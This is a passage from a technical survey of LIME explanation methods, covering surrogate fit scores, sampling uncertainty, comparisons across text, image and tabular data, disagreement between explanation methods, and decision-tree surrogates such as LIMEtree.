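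For tables, refitting on raw values can show how much the bins cost. When the output rises steadily with a column, the score can go from 0.06 to 1. If the score stays low, the bins may still be at fault, because a straight line through raw values fails too when the model jumps. A sharper test costs one more query per copy. For each row of zeros and ones, LIME would draw two table rows, $x$ and $x'$, instead of one. Half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variation that no surrogate on these features can reproduce:

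$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid z)\bigr] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\bigr]$$

If this is nearly as large as the total variation, adding interactions will not help.

For surrogates that use raw values, *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* recommends switching to binned inputs and adding hand-made interaction terms. It shows low-fidelity explanations of a model trained on data from the formula $x_1 x_4 + |x_8|\,x_9^2$ plus noise. If the columns are independent and symmetric around zero, a linear surrogate fitted to raw values across the whole table has a fit score of 0, because the effects of high and low values in each column cancel out. Binning captures part of the second term, since values of $x_9$ at either extreme raise the output, but the first term needs an interaction.

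When a classifier's response is flat, its outputs for the perturbed copies span little or no range. In Molnar's spam example, the decision tree gives the comment "PSY is a good guy" a spam probability of 0.17. Deleting words never changes the predicted class, and every coefficient is zero. If the outputs are all identical, the fit score is zero divided by zero, and the R version of LIME stops with an error. In *Interpreting Text Classification Model with LIME*, Adyatama met this error with a game review containing only the word "yes". He attributes it to the sparse word matrix, but any classifier that gives every copy the same output would trigger it.

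When the surrogate keeps too few features, the score drops by an amount that depends on the sampling. Suppose a model adds the same amount for each of 100 features and the surrogate keeps ten. With image segments, the score is 0.10, because the ten account for a tenth of the variation. With words, it is about 0.85 if all copies have equal weight. Words tend to disappear together, so a copy that has more of the ten words usually has more of the other 90. The ten coefficients therefore include much of the effect of those 90 and come out about 8.5 times too large. Refitting with all 100 words brings each coefficient back to its true value. LIME's Python package sets no practical limit on the number of features for images, while its documentation gives a default of ten for tables.

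The last check is to narrow the kernel. The *OptiLIME* paper uses a model fitted to points from the curve $x \sin x + 10$ to show that a line fitted over too large a neighbourhood no longer follows the curve. On a plain sine wave, the slope is 1 where the curve crosses zero going up. A line fitted to evenly spread copies over half a period around that point has a slope of 0.77 and a fit score of 0.99. Over a full period, the slope is 0.30 and the score is 0.61. Over two periods, the slope is −0.08, which has the wrong sign, and the score is 0.15. If the score rises as the kernel narrows, the kernel's width was part of the reason for the low score, provided that enough copies still carry weight, because a line can fit a few influential copies by chance.

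### Poor fit with the right ranking

When a rule needs five words at once, the surrogate's score for a long text is only 0.43, but each of the five words has a coefficient of about 0.14 and all other coefficients are close to zero. With 5,000 equally weighted copies, sampling noise moves each coefficient by about 0.01, so the five words stand out clearly even though the linear fit does not capture how they combine.

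The same rule for five image segments has a score of 0.16. Each relevant coefficient is about 0.06, and the noise with 1,000 copies is again about 0.01, so these segments stand out too. If the rule needs ten segments, only one copy in 1,024 shows all ten, and LIME may not draw any. The ranking is then unreliable because each coefficient is about 0.002, no larger than the noise, rather than because the score is low.

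For segments that LIME switches on and off by coin flips, the ratio of a coefficient to its standard error is roughly

$$t_j = \sqrt{\frac{n\, r_j^2}{1 - R^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of equally weighted copies and $r_j^2$ is the share of the output variation that segment $j$ accounts for. With 1,000 copies, a segment that accounts for 1% of the variation has a coefficient more than three times its standard error, even if the surrogate as a whole explains little else. A coefficient well above the noise is still an average over the neighbourhood, and it can be wrong for the original input, like the positive coefficient for "good" in "not good".

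Users can test a ranking directly by removing the top features and querying the model again. The eli5 tutorial does this with a post about kidney stones that a classifier assigned to the medical class with a probability of 0.995. Removing six highlighted words, including "kidney", "medication" and "pain", lowered the probability to 0.376. The words matter as a group, although a comparison with removing six randomly chosen words would make the test stronger.

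### High scores that mislead

LIME computes the fit score on the copies it used for the fit, so adding a feature almost always raises the score, whether or not the feature is relevant. If the outputs have no relation to the features at all, a least-squares line with $d$ features and $n$ equally weighted copies has an expected score of

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{d}{n-1}$$

With 200 segments and 1,000 copies, a line fitted to pure noise has an expected score of 0.20. On fresh copies, the same line would do worse than predicting the mean and score about −0.25. For a table with ten columns and 5,000 copies, the expected score is only 0.002. The outputs of an image classifier with a fixed fill contain no actual noise, but interactions among many segments affect a linear fit much as noise would.

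Adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of features, removes this inflation when the surrogate keeps all of them:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1}$$

The fit score does not correct for choosing the features on the same data. If LIME picks the ten strongest of 200 irrelevant segments, the expected score is about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for ten segments chosen in advance. Using too few copies also inflates the score. To save time, Adyatama reduces the number of copies to ten and keeps every word as a feature. For a review with ten or more distinct words, least squares without a penalty could match all ten outputs exactly.

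Testing on fresh copies would expose this kind of overfitting, but not copies that are too much alike or too unlike real inputs. The eli5 tutorial explains a classifier that uses groups of four or five characters as features. A surrogate based on whole words agreed with it on 92% of held-out copies, and that figure does not show that the classifier doesn't use words as features. A surrogate based on characters was closer to how the classifier works, but it agreed on only 56% of copies when trained on 5,000 and on 86% when trained on 50,000. The lower score came from a shortage of copies, since there are far more characters than words.

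When the tutorial then changed at most three characters per copy, agreement rose to 99.9% because nearly all copies stayed in the medical class. But the surrogate gave the original post a probability of 0.96 for that class, while the classifier gave 0.57. eli5's documentation warns that a high score may mean only that the generated copies are too easy and uniform, or that the weights leave a neighbourhood too small to be interesting.

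Different explanations can also have similar scores. For the post about kidney stones, eli5's default linear surrogate agreed with the classifier on 98.6% of held-out copies. A decision tree that used only "kidney" and "pain" agreed on 98.4%. A user could not tell from these figures whether "medication" and "stones" matter.

A high fit score on altered copies does not guarantee that the surrogate describes how the model treats real inputs. A model could apply a biased rule to ordinary table rows and a harmless linear rule to rows with impossible combinations of values. Most of LIME's copies would get the harmless rule, and the surrogate would fit them well. Molnar lists this kind of deliberate manipulation among LIME's limitations, since a data scientist could use it to hide bias.

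### Other measures, and outputs that barely vary

The fit score measures error relative to how much the outputs vary, so even a tiny error gives a low score if the outputs hardly vary. For example, the slope at the top of a sine wave is 0, and a line fitted to copies spread evenly on both sides is correctly flat. This line predicts no better than the mean, so its score is 0 however narrow the neighbourhood, even though the curve falls by only 0.005 within 0.1 units of the top.

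A single copy can also change the score drastically. Suppose an image has 50 segments and the outputs for 999 copies follow a line exactly, with a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The score is 1. Adding one copy with an output of 0.5 lowers the score to about 0.05, because that copy accounts for almost all of the variation. A repeat run without it could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about the fit.

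*An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (2020) reports two measures, the fit score and the error at the original input. eli5 measures how often the surrogate and the classifier predict the same class for altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies near the original. It also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of class probabilities and is 0 when they match. eli5 calculates both measures on copies that were not used to fit the surrogate.

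The table below compares four simple cases. In each, the copies have equal weights and there are enough of them to make sampling noise negligible. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Each model's predicted class depends on whether its probability exceeds 0.5. In the third case, half of the copies contain "medication" and half have an odd length.

| Black-box behaviour | Fit score | Typical error | Error at the original | Same class |
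|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text, five words all required | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 100% |
| Image, five segments all required | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 97% |
| "Medication" or odd length | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0 | 75% |
| Output near 0.99, varying irregularly by 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | about 0.001 | 100% |

The measures rank the surrogates differently. In the image case, the surrogate never predicts the class of the original image, but it matches the model's prediction on 97% of copies because the model rarely predicts that class for a copy either. In the medication case, the surrogate is exactly right at the original but wrong on about a quarter of the other copies. The error at the original covers only one point and does not test any individual coefficient. The typical error is the most useful measure to report with the fit score because it distinguishes a flat response from a serious misfit.

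### Reported scores and cut-offs

The results list in LIME's Python package contains only features and coefficients, so users have to look up the fit score and the surrogate's prediction for the original input separately. The R package puts the score in the same table as the coefficients, as "model_r2", and labels it "explanation fit" in its text display.

Binning is a likely cause of the scores of about 0.67 to 0.70 in the iris example for the R package lime. The random forest predicts setosa for all five flowers. Setosa makes up 31% of the training flowers, so the lowest quarter of a measurement can't contain every setosa flower, and the forest still predicts setosa for some copies coded 0. The intercepts support this explanation, because the surrogates still predict a setosa probability of 0.12 to 0.13 when both chosen features are off.

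Neither package gives a threshold for a good score. The R package's manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* by Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty, describes the score only as the quality of the model used for the explanation. eli5's documentation advises against trusting an explanation when the quality of the fit is low, but it does not define low. Adyatama calls a fit of 80% great and doubts the accuracy of an explanation with a fit of 27%, but gives no reason for either judgement.

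The low score of 27% is most likely caused by saturation of the probabilities, since the review had a predicted probability of 100%. Adyatama's classifier is naive Bayes on the presence or absence of word stems, so its log-odds are a sum with one term per stem. A linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds should match them almost exactly, except where two words share a stem. Fitting one would test this explanation.

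A universal threshold would also treat the data types differently without good reason. If a model requires two features at once, the surrogate's fit score is about 0.75 for a long text, 0.67 for an image and 0.40 for a table. A threshold of 0.5 would reject only the table's explanation, although the surrogate identifies the correct two features in all three cases. To justify a threshold, researchers would need to show, separately for each data type and sampling scheme, that explanations scoring above it are correct more often than those below it.

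The score is more useful for comparing settings on the same input. Gaudel and colleagues used it to choose each method's kernel width before checking the explanations against the known features of simple models. For one classifier of light curves from stars, S-LIME covered 68% of these features and LIME covered 45%. For the same kind of classifier on another set of time series, the figures were 51% and 49%. These results support using the score to tune a method, but they don't establish a score above which an explanation is safe to rely on.

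### Uncertainty from sampling

A surrogate can fit poorly and still have stable coefficients, because sampling uncertainty and poor fit are separate problems. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, separate them with BayesLIME, a version of LIME that gives each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains the value with a stated probability. Their model of the black-box output for copy $i$ is

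$$y_i = \phi^{\top} z_i + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_i}\right)$$

where $\phi$ contains the coefficients and $\epsilon_i$ is the surrogate's error, with more room for error in copies that have less weight. As the number of copies grows, the intervals around the coefficients shrink to zero, while the error term converges to the misfit of the best line.

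In one explanation of a prediction from criminal-justice records, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped, so it was unclear which column mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to rank "Female" first. LIME's coefficients at the two sample sizes contradicted each other, and its output did not indicate that the first set was unreliable.

Slack and colleagues tested 95% intervals from 100 copies against coefficients estimated from 10,000. The intervals contained those coefficients 95.5% and 96.9% of the time for two tables, 91.4% to 94.8% for four classes of ImageNet photographs, and 95.2% to 97.2% for handwritten digits. This is good calibration, but the reference values are the coefficients of the best-fitting line, so the test doesn't show how well that line describes the classifier. For example, the interval for "good" in "not good" could be very narrow around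 +0.1 even if the line describes the classifier poorly.

The method can also estimate how many more copies an explanation needs. After $S$ initial copies, the number still required is

$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar{\pi}\,\bigl[W / \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\bigr]^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted mean squared error of the surrogate, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average weight and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals. Slack and colleagues call $W$ the width of the interval, but in this formula it is the distance from the centre to either end. If a surrogate is typically off by 0.15 and all weights are 1, it takes about 860 copies in total to pin each coefficient down to within 0.02, and about 3,460 for 0.01. A poorer fit increases $s^2$ and therefore the number of copies, which is the one direct link between misfit and sampling uncertainty.

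The 4 in the formula is the reciprocal of the variance of a coin flip, 1/4, so it suits LIME's image sampling. By the same reasoning, the factor would be about 5.3 for a table with four bins per column and 6 for a long text. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 copies at the loosest precision and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed default therefore wastes queries on some images and leaves the explanations of others uncertain.

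BayesLIME can use fewer queries by choosing the copies for which the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, this focused sampling stabilised the error estimate within a few hundred queries, while random sampling took over 1,000. Slack and colleagues also report that explanations from BayesLIME and its SHAP counterpart were on average 53% more stable across similar inputs. For the same copies and weights, BayesLIME's average coefficients are identical to LIME's, so the gain must come from the choice of copies, not the intervals.

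One proposed measure of explanation quality is the probability density of a zero error. This density is approximately $0.4/s$, where $s$ is the typical size of the error, so surrogates with small absolute errors score higher. A surrogate that is typically off by 0.28 scores 1.4, and one that is typically off by 0.001 scores about 400, even if the second only predicts the mean of a flat response.

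They compared this measure with LIME's fidelity by generating explanations of 15 digit images, using between 3 and about 3,200 copies per explanation, and selecting the best explanation of each image under each measure. They then hid the segments ranked most important and asked 31 people to name the digit. People were wrong 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME had chosen the segments and 25.7% when LIME had, so BayesLIME's segments seem to have mattered slightly more. The reported standard errors of 0.003 are inconsistent with the reported p-value of 0.028, because a five-point gap with errors that small would give a much lower p-value. If fidelity was LIME's usual fit score, the comparison also disadvantaged LIME, because a surrogate with 20 segments and only three copies can score close to 1.

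BayesLIME's intervals did worse when *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) later tested them for users who have a fixed set of predictions and cannot query the model. The intervals contained the reference values no more than 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide, even though the researchers let BayesLIME fit curves as well as lines. BayesLIME assumes unlimited queries, so its calibration on freshly sampled copies does not carry over to a fixed set of predictions.

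## Fit, stability and agreement measured across data types

The fit score of LIME's surrogate measures its error relative to the variation of the classifier's outputs, which depends on the neighbourhood. A typical error of 0.05 gives a score of 0.97 if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.31 if the standard deviation is 0.06. A score of 0.7 for a text and 0.5 for a photograph therefore does not show that LIME explains the text better.

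The choice of on/off features can change the score even when the black-box model and the input stay the same. Suppose a long review contains two particular words in the same sentence, and a classifier returns 1 only if both are present. With one feature per word, the surrogate scores about 0.75 when all copies have equal weight. With one feature per sentence, it scores 1, because the output then depends on a single feature.

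A fair comparison of data types would use the same number of features, the same on/off patterns and weights, and the same kind of output for each type, and would score every surrogate on fresh copies. No study found so far does this for text, images and tables. Published comparisons are looser, and many measure fidelity by something other than the fit score.

### Text and images

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is an early one. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, repeated the two main uses from the original LIME paper. For text, they explained a support vector machine that separated newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, using 717 test posts. For images, they explained the top class that the Inception V3 network gave to a sample of 200 ImageNet photographs. They measured fidelity as

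$$F = \frac{1}{1 + |f(x) - g(x)|}$$

where $f$ is the black-box output and $g$ is the surrogate's prediction. Average fidelity was lower for the photographs than for the posts, and they considered even the posts' values little better than random.

This measure makes large errors look small. An error of 0.1 gives a fidelity of 0.91, and an error of 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities, still gives 0.5. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of data type, because the posts had two possible classes and the photographs about a thousand, and the classifiers were of different kinds. The sample sizes went no higher than 500, which is a tenth of LIME's default for text but half of its default for images.

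Rahnama and Boström also tested whether LIME's copies come from the same distribution as real inputs. They compared the copies of each post with the most similar training posts. With samples of 20, they found a difference for every post, and the classifier's outputs also differed for 72% of the posts. For photographs, they compared the copies with random pictures of the predicted class. They found a difference for every picture with samples of five or more, and the outputs differed even with samples of two.

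Some difference is inevitable in both cases. Training posts contain words that the explained post lacks, whereas LIME's copies never do, and a complete photograph of a dog will usually get a higher "dog" probability than one with half its segments covered. The paper states that both shifts were larger for images, but its tables show this only for the outputs. For the inputs, the test statistic with samples of 100 was about 13 for images and 25 for text. A shift does not by itself mean a poor fit, because a linear surrogate can match an additive model exactly even on very unnatural copies. Rahnama and Boström found that a larger shift was associated with lower fidelity only in some cases.

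Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, covered film reviews from IMDb and ImageNet photographs. The features were whole sentences in the reviews and 16 segments in each photograph. The black-box models were a small convolutional network for reviews and ResNet-101, a much deeper one, for photographs. One of their measures, the truthful gap, uses the Fourier terms that SPEX also relies on:

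$$T(f, g) = \sum_{|S| \le 3} \bigl(\hat{f}_S - \hat{g}_S\bigr)^2$$

The sum runs over all groups $S$ of up to three features, and $\hat{f}_S$ and $\hat{g}_S$ are the coefficients of that group in the black-box model and the surrogate. The gap is zero only if the surrogate matches the black-box coefficient for every group, so a linear surrogate cannot reach zero when features interact in pairs or triples.

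| Method | Reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.343 | 0.738 |
| SHAP | 1.390 | 2.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.438 | 1.848 |
| Faith-Shap, which adds interactions to SHAP | 15.528 | 0.430 |

LIME's gap is seven times as large for reviews as for photographs, but SHAP and integrated gradients have larger gaps for photographs than for reviews. The ranking of data types by gap therefore depends on the explanation method.

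The published gaps are also puzzlingly large. The review classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a surrogate that always returned 0 would have a gap of at most 1. Either LIME's surrogate was much worse than that, or the published values are on a different scale from the definition. The results for photographs suggest a different scale. By definition, the gap cannot exceed the mean squared error over all on/off patterns, and for ResNet-18, a smaller network, that error is about 0.07 in the paper's results. A gap ten times as large for ResNet-101 would be surprising.

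The paper's results for photographs alone are easier to interpret. For each picture, Zhang, He and colleagues measured the surrogate's typical error over all copies with at most a given number of segments hidden. These are the results for ResNet-18:

| Most segments hidden, out of 16 | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.221 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 0.215 | 0.196 |
| 8 | 0.238 | 0.232 |
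| 16 | 0.258 | 0.238 |

LIME's surrogate is off by 0.23 even on the copies closest to the photograph. Only 17 of the 65,536 possible copies have at most one segment hidden, so coin flips almost never produce one, and the surrogate has to extrapolate to them. SHAP's surrogate always matches the output for the original and is more accurate on copies close to it. Over all copies, the two methods are almost equally accurate. Testing only nearly complete images would therefore make SHAP look far more faithful, while hiding half of the segments on average would show little difference.

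### Differences within tables

Fit can vary as much within a data type as between types. In the S-LIME experiments, LIME's highest and lowest average fit scores both came from tabular data.

Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, trained one neural network to detect faults in a power system and another to predict the energy use of buildings. The fault data have 12,001 rows with six current and voltage readings, and the building data have 2,503 rows with columns such as floor area, age and building type. They define LIME's fidelity as its fit score averaged over the test cases, and report that LIME works well for faults but not for energy use.

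The paper gives no LIME fit scores to support this. Its fidelity values of 1.00 for faults and 0.998 for energy use are for SHAP, and they measure whether SHAP's contributions add up to the network's output. SHAP is designed to ensure that they do, and a method can pass this test while describing the neighbourhood badly. The paper also reports an $R^2$ of 0.67 for energy use, but this measures the network's own accuracy on buildings it had not seen.

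Nanduri and colleagues attribute LIME's poor fit for energy use to a very non-linear relation between building type and consumption. Each type has its own yes-or-no column, which cannot have a curved effect by itself, so the non-linearity would have to be an interaction, for instance between building type and floor area. The encoding may also contribute. If LIME draws the four type columns independently, matching each type's frequency in the data, about half of its copies are impossible buildings with no type or several types. LIME could avoid these copies by treating building type as one column with four categories.

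*SymTorch* (2026) tests LIME on eight tabular datasets, using different measures of fit for classification and regression. For the six classification datasets, it reports how far the surrogate's class probabilities are from the network's at the explained row. For the two regression datasets, it reports the weighted squared error over the neighbourhood. The classification results therefore do not show how well the surrogate fits around the explained row, and the two measures do not provide a single scale for ranking all eight datasets.

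### Sampling noise

Explanations vary between runs for all three data types, though not for every input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) distinguishes stability, the average similarity between explanations of one input that come from different random neighbourhoods, from regularity, the average similarity between an input's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours. Low stability is a fault of the sampling, but low regularity may accurately reflect a black-box model that treats similar inputs differently.

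Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME repeatedly on text and tabular data. In one text task, a naive Bayes classifier had to distinguish posts about encryption from posts about electronics. For one encryption post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in each of 100 runs. For a second post, most of the selected words had nothing to do with either subject. When the classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, the selected words varied between runs. On COMPAS criminal-justice records, LIME consistently selected the same five columns over 50 runs, including age, race and the number of prior offences.

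They consider the COMPAS explanations trustworthy because the selection barely changed between runs and was the same for two defendants. This conclusion is too strong, because repeated runs reveal only sampling noise.

The most detailed evidence for text comes from Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*. They used eli5's version of LIME to explain the transformer models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They varied the number of altered copies of each text from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000.

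| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to the default explanation | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDb film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The explanations of long reviews changed most. With fewer than 4,000 copies of a review, even a small change in the number of copies gave a noticeably different explanation. Explanations of short texts were fairly stable with far fewer copies than the default. Burger and colleagues point out that an earlier study of LIME on text used only 500 copies and so greatly overestimated LIME's instability.

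BERT and its relatives are small by the standards of current language models, so the figures for BERT may not hold for larger models. The SPEX and ProxySPEX experiments used larger models, but they measured how well surrogates fit, not how much LIME's explanations vary between runs.

In the stratified-sampling and GLIME experiments on images, run-to-run variation depended on the number of segments and on the kernel. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares rankings from repeated LIME runs on scanned documents and similarly finds that the segmentation method affects their consistency more than any other setting tested. Ordinary segmentation algorithms cut text and layout into many irregular pieces. Segments that follow the page layout are usually fewer and more coherent, and their rankings are more consistent.

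The number of features may matter more than the data type. Long reviews and finely divided images require LIME to estimate many coefficients, most of them small, from a limited number of copies. A photograph with ten segments could well have a more stable explanation than a review with 200 distinct words, while a photograph with 200 segments could well have a less stable one than a short sentence. Larger units give less detail, because a stable coefficient for a whole paragraph does not show which line in it influenced the classifier.

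*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that LIME explains a single predicted value and ignores how uncertain the black-box model is about it. This uncertainty is separate from sampling noise, which LIME also leaves out, so an explanation may be perfectly stable even when the model could easily have made a different prediction.

### Dependence on settings

Drawing more copies reduces sampling noise but does not show whether the neighbourhood is the right size. Zhang, Song and colleagues created tables with eight columns and used a decision tree to divide the rows into six groups. In each group, only three columns were supposed to determine the class. They trained a random forest and ran LIME 100 times on one row from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the columns on which the tree split and missed the ones that mattered locally. When they drew the copies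 for one row from a region a tenth as wide, LIME found all three local columns.

Their result agrees with Kopper's simulations, in which a wide kernel averaged over different local slopes. But the description of the data is incomplete. All values lie between 0 and 1, the three columns have coefficients of 1, and a row is positive if the weighted sum is at least 0. As described, every row would be positive, so the experiment must have used a slightly different setup.

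The number of copies has a comparable influence for text, as does segmentation for images. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, separates poor fidelity from instability and attributes poor fidelity to unsuitable copies, a surrogate that is too simple, or inadequate features. All of these can occur with any data type. A study that reports fidelity without its sampling scheme, kernel and features is therefore hard to compare with other studies.

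### Disagreement between explanation methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured agreement between explanation methods, rather than fit, on all three data types. They compared LIME with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from altered copies of the input, and with four methods that use the black-box model's gradients. The tabular datasets were COMPAS, with seven columns, and German Credit, with 20. For text, they explained an LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, that sorted news sentences by topic. For images, they used ResNet-18.

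On COMPAS, when the black-box model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the columns in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, and on both tables they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. For text, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME's rankings correlated with those of other methods at 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP's.

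On images, agreement between methods depended on whether they ranked segments or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both used segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95% of their top features. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

These figures don't show which data type has the most agreement, because chance agreement differs between them. Two random rankings of seven columns agree on a given position one time in seven, compared with one time in 44 for the words of a 44-word sentence. On COMPAS, which has only seven columns, any two top-five lists must share at least three. The photograph segments came from PASCAL VOC, where people outlined the objects, so there were probably few segments to rank. The segment comparison also included only LIME and KernelSHAP, which both fit a weighted line to on/off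 copies and are more alike than LIME and a gradient method.

Disagreement does not prove that either method has made a mistake. In "not good", for example, the average effect of "good" and its effect in the original text have opposite signs, and both are calculated correctly. Zhang, He and colleagues give a numerical example with three features coded as 1 or −1:

$$f = \tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac13 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_3 - \tfrac15 x_1 x_2 + \tfrac16 x_1 x_3 - \tfrac17 x_2 x_3$$

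LIME and SHAP would match the function everywhere if it lacked its last three terms. With those terms, no linear function can match it at all eight possible inputs, and the two methods produce different fits. When all features are on, the function returns 0.240, which SHAP matches exactly, while LIME predicts 0.417. When all are off, the function returns −0.593, and LIME's −0.417 is closer than SHAP's −0.240. LIME recovers all three single-feature coefficients and has a fit score of 0.83 over the eight inputs, but it does not match the function at any of them.

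Greater agreement between explanation methods does not necessarily mean better explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way of training the black-box model that rewards this agreement. Agreement then rises because the model has changed, while the explanation methods stay the same.

People have no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts in their work. In a separate survey about COMPAS explanations, 86% of responses showed people either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. Measuring each surrogate's error on the altered copies of the input that matter for the decision would give them a better basis for choosing.

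### Rewording a text

Some tests apply to only one data type. Only text can be reworded without changing its meaning, and Burger and colleagues used such rewording to test how much LIME's explanations depend on words that seem unimportant. In a description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place in the explanation, although the predicted disease, peptic ulcers, stayed the same.

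The table gives the share of the top words that remained in three situations: running LIME again on the same text, replacing random words with similar ones, and making small changes chosen to alter the explanation. Each figure is a range over BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

| Texts | Top words counted | Same text again | Random rewording | Targeted rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 2 | 87–93% | 72–79% | 71–78% |
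| Symptoms | 3 | 76–88% | 77–85% | 67–74% |
| IMDb reviews | 5 | 82–83% | 78–84% | 72–75% |

For film reviews, random rewording changed the top words only slightly more than rerunning LIME did, so much of the apparent sensitivity to wording was sampling noise. Targeted rewording removed about another tenth of the top words. For the shortest texts, random rewording changed the top words about as much as targeted rewording did. The experiment allowed at least three replacements per text, more than a quarter of an 11-token sentence, and an explanation may reasonably change after an edit that large.

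It is also unclear how much of the change comes from LIME. The rewording had to preserve the predicted class, but the classifier's probability and its use of individual words could still change. If BERT relies less on "joint" after the edit, a faithful explanation should rank the word lower. To separate LIME's contribution from BERT's, researchers could delete "joint" from both versions and compare how much the classifier's output changes in each.

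## Methods that improve the fit, and the data types they work for

A method that improves LIME's fit can change the surrogate, the altered copies or the on/off features, and it can recover only the fit lost at the step it changes. *Which LIME should I trust?* lists 48 variants of LIME: 21 for tables, six for images, two for text, nine for all three, and ten for other data, such as audio or time series. The classification is loose, since LIMEtree is listed under tables although Sokol and Flach tested it on photographs.

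### Decision trees as surrogates

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested decision trees as an alternative to linear surrogates in 2016. A regression tree splits the copies by one feature at a time and predicts the mean output of each final group, or leaf. Trees suit rules that require several features at once. If a classifier requires five image segments, a tree with five splits reproduces it exactly, while a linear surrogate has a fit score of 0.16. Linear surrogates are better for additive models. When ten segments contribute equally, a linear surrogate fits perfectly, but a tree with three levels scores only 0.30, and an exact tree would need 1,024 leaves.

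LIMEtree, by Sokol and Flach, fits one tree to several classes, so the explanations for "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever" share the same splits. It adds levels until the tree's error is small enough. One version then replaces each leaf's mean with the black-box output for the copy in that leaf with the fewest features switched off. The tree then matches the black box exactly for one copy per leaf, including the original input.

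Relabelling can worsen the fit elsewhere. For "not good", a tree with a single split on "not" predicts 0.2 with the word and 0.7 without it, and its fit score is 0.71. Relabelling changes these values to 0.1, the classifier's output for "not good", and 0.9, its output for "good". The tree now matches the classifier exactly on the original text, but its fit score falls to 0.43. A second split, on "good", would make the tree exact for all four copies.

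Sokol and Flach prove that relabelling gives perfect fidelity for explanations read from the tree's structure, such as "if this segment were hidden, the class would change". This requires a one-to-one encoding, which text has and images have if the fill is fixed. For perfect fidelity on every copy, the tree also needs a leaf for each of the $2^d$ combinations of $d$ features, which takes 1,024 queries to the black-box model for ten features and about a million for 20. Such a tree records the model's output for every combination, so its perfect score does not show that the model's behaviour is simple.

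Binned tables fail the condition because many rows share the same zeros and ones. Sokol and Flach instead draw complete rows first and fit the tree's splits to the raw values. The guarantee no longer holds, but the fit can still improve greatly. For the earlier model that returns 1 when two columns are both above their medians, a line on LIME's default bins scored 0.22, while a tree on the raw values matches the model everywhere with only two splits.

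To test LIMEtree, Sokol and Flach explained the Inception v3 network's predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs. They filled hidden segments with black and measured the weighted squared error over every possible combination of visible and hidden segments. The table shows the results for the network's top class.

| Surrogate | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Line with all segments | 0.0343 | 0.19 |
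| Tree | 0.0069 | 0.08 |
| Tree with relabelled leaves | 0.0144 | 0.12 |
| Complete tree | 0 | 0 |

All the surrogates used the same copies, so an easier neighbourhood cannot explain the gain. The trees' average depth was 56% of the number of segments, which is deeper than a reader would like, but a depth of 33% was enough to match the linear surrogate. For nine segments, this means three levels and at most eight leaves, while the linear surrogate has ten numbers including its intercept. The paper also gives errors for several classes together, but its three-class figure for the tree is lower than the separate class errors imply, so the one-class results are safer to use.

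A tree can add information to LIME's coefficients, as a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball shows. The network assigned "tennis ball" a probability of 99.6%, and LIME gave the ball's segment by far the largest coefficient for that class. The tree showed that the ball's segment was not sufficient for that prediction. When Sokol and Flach kept it visible but hid two neighbouring segments, the network predicted "golden retriever" with a probability of 91%.

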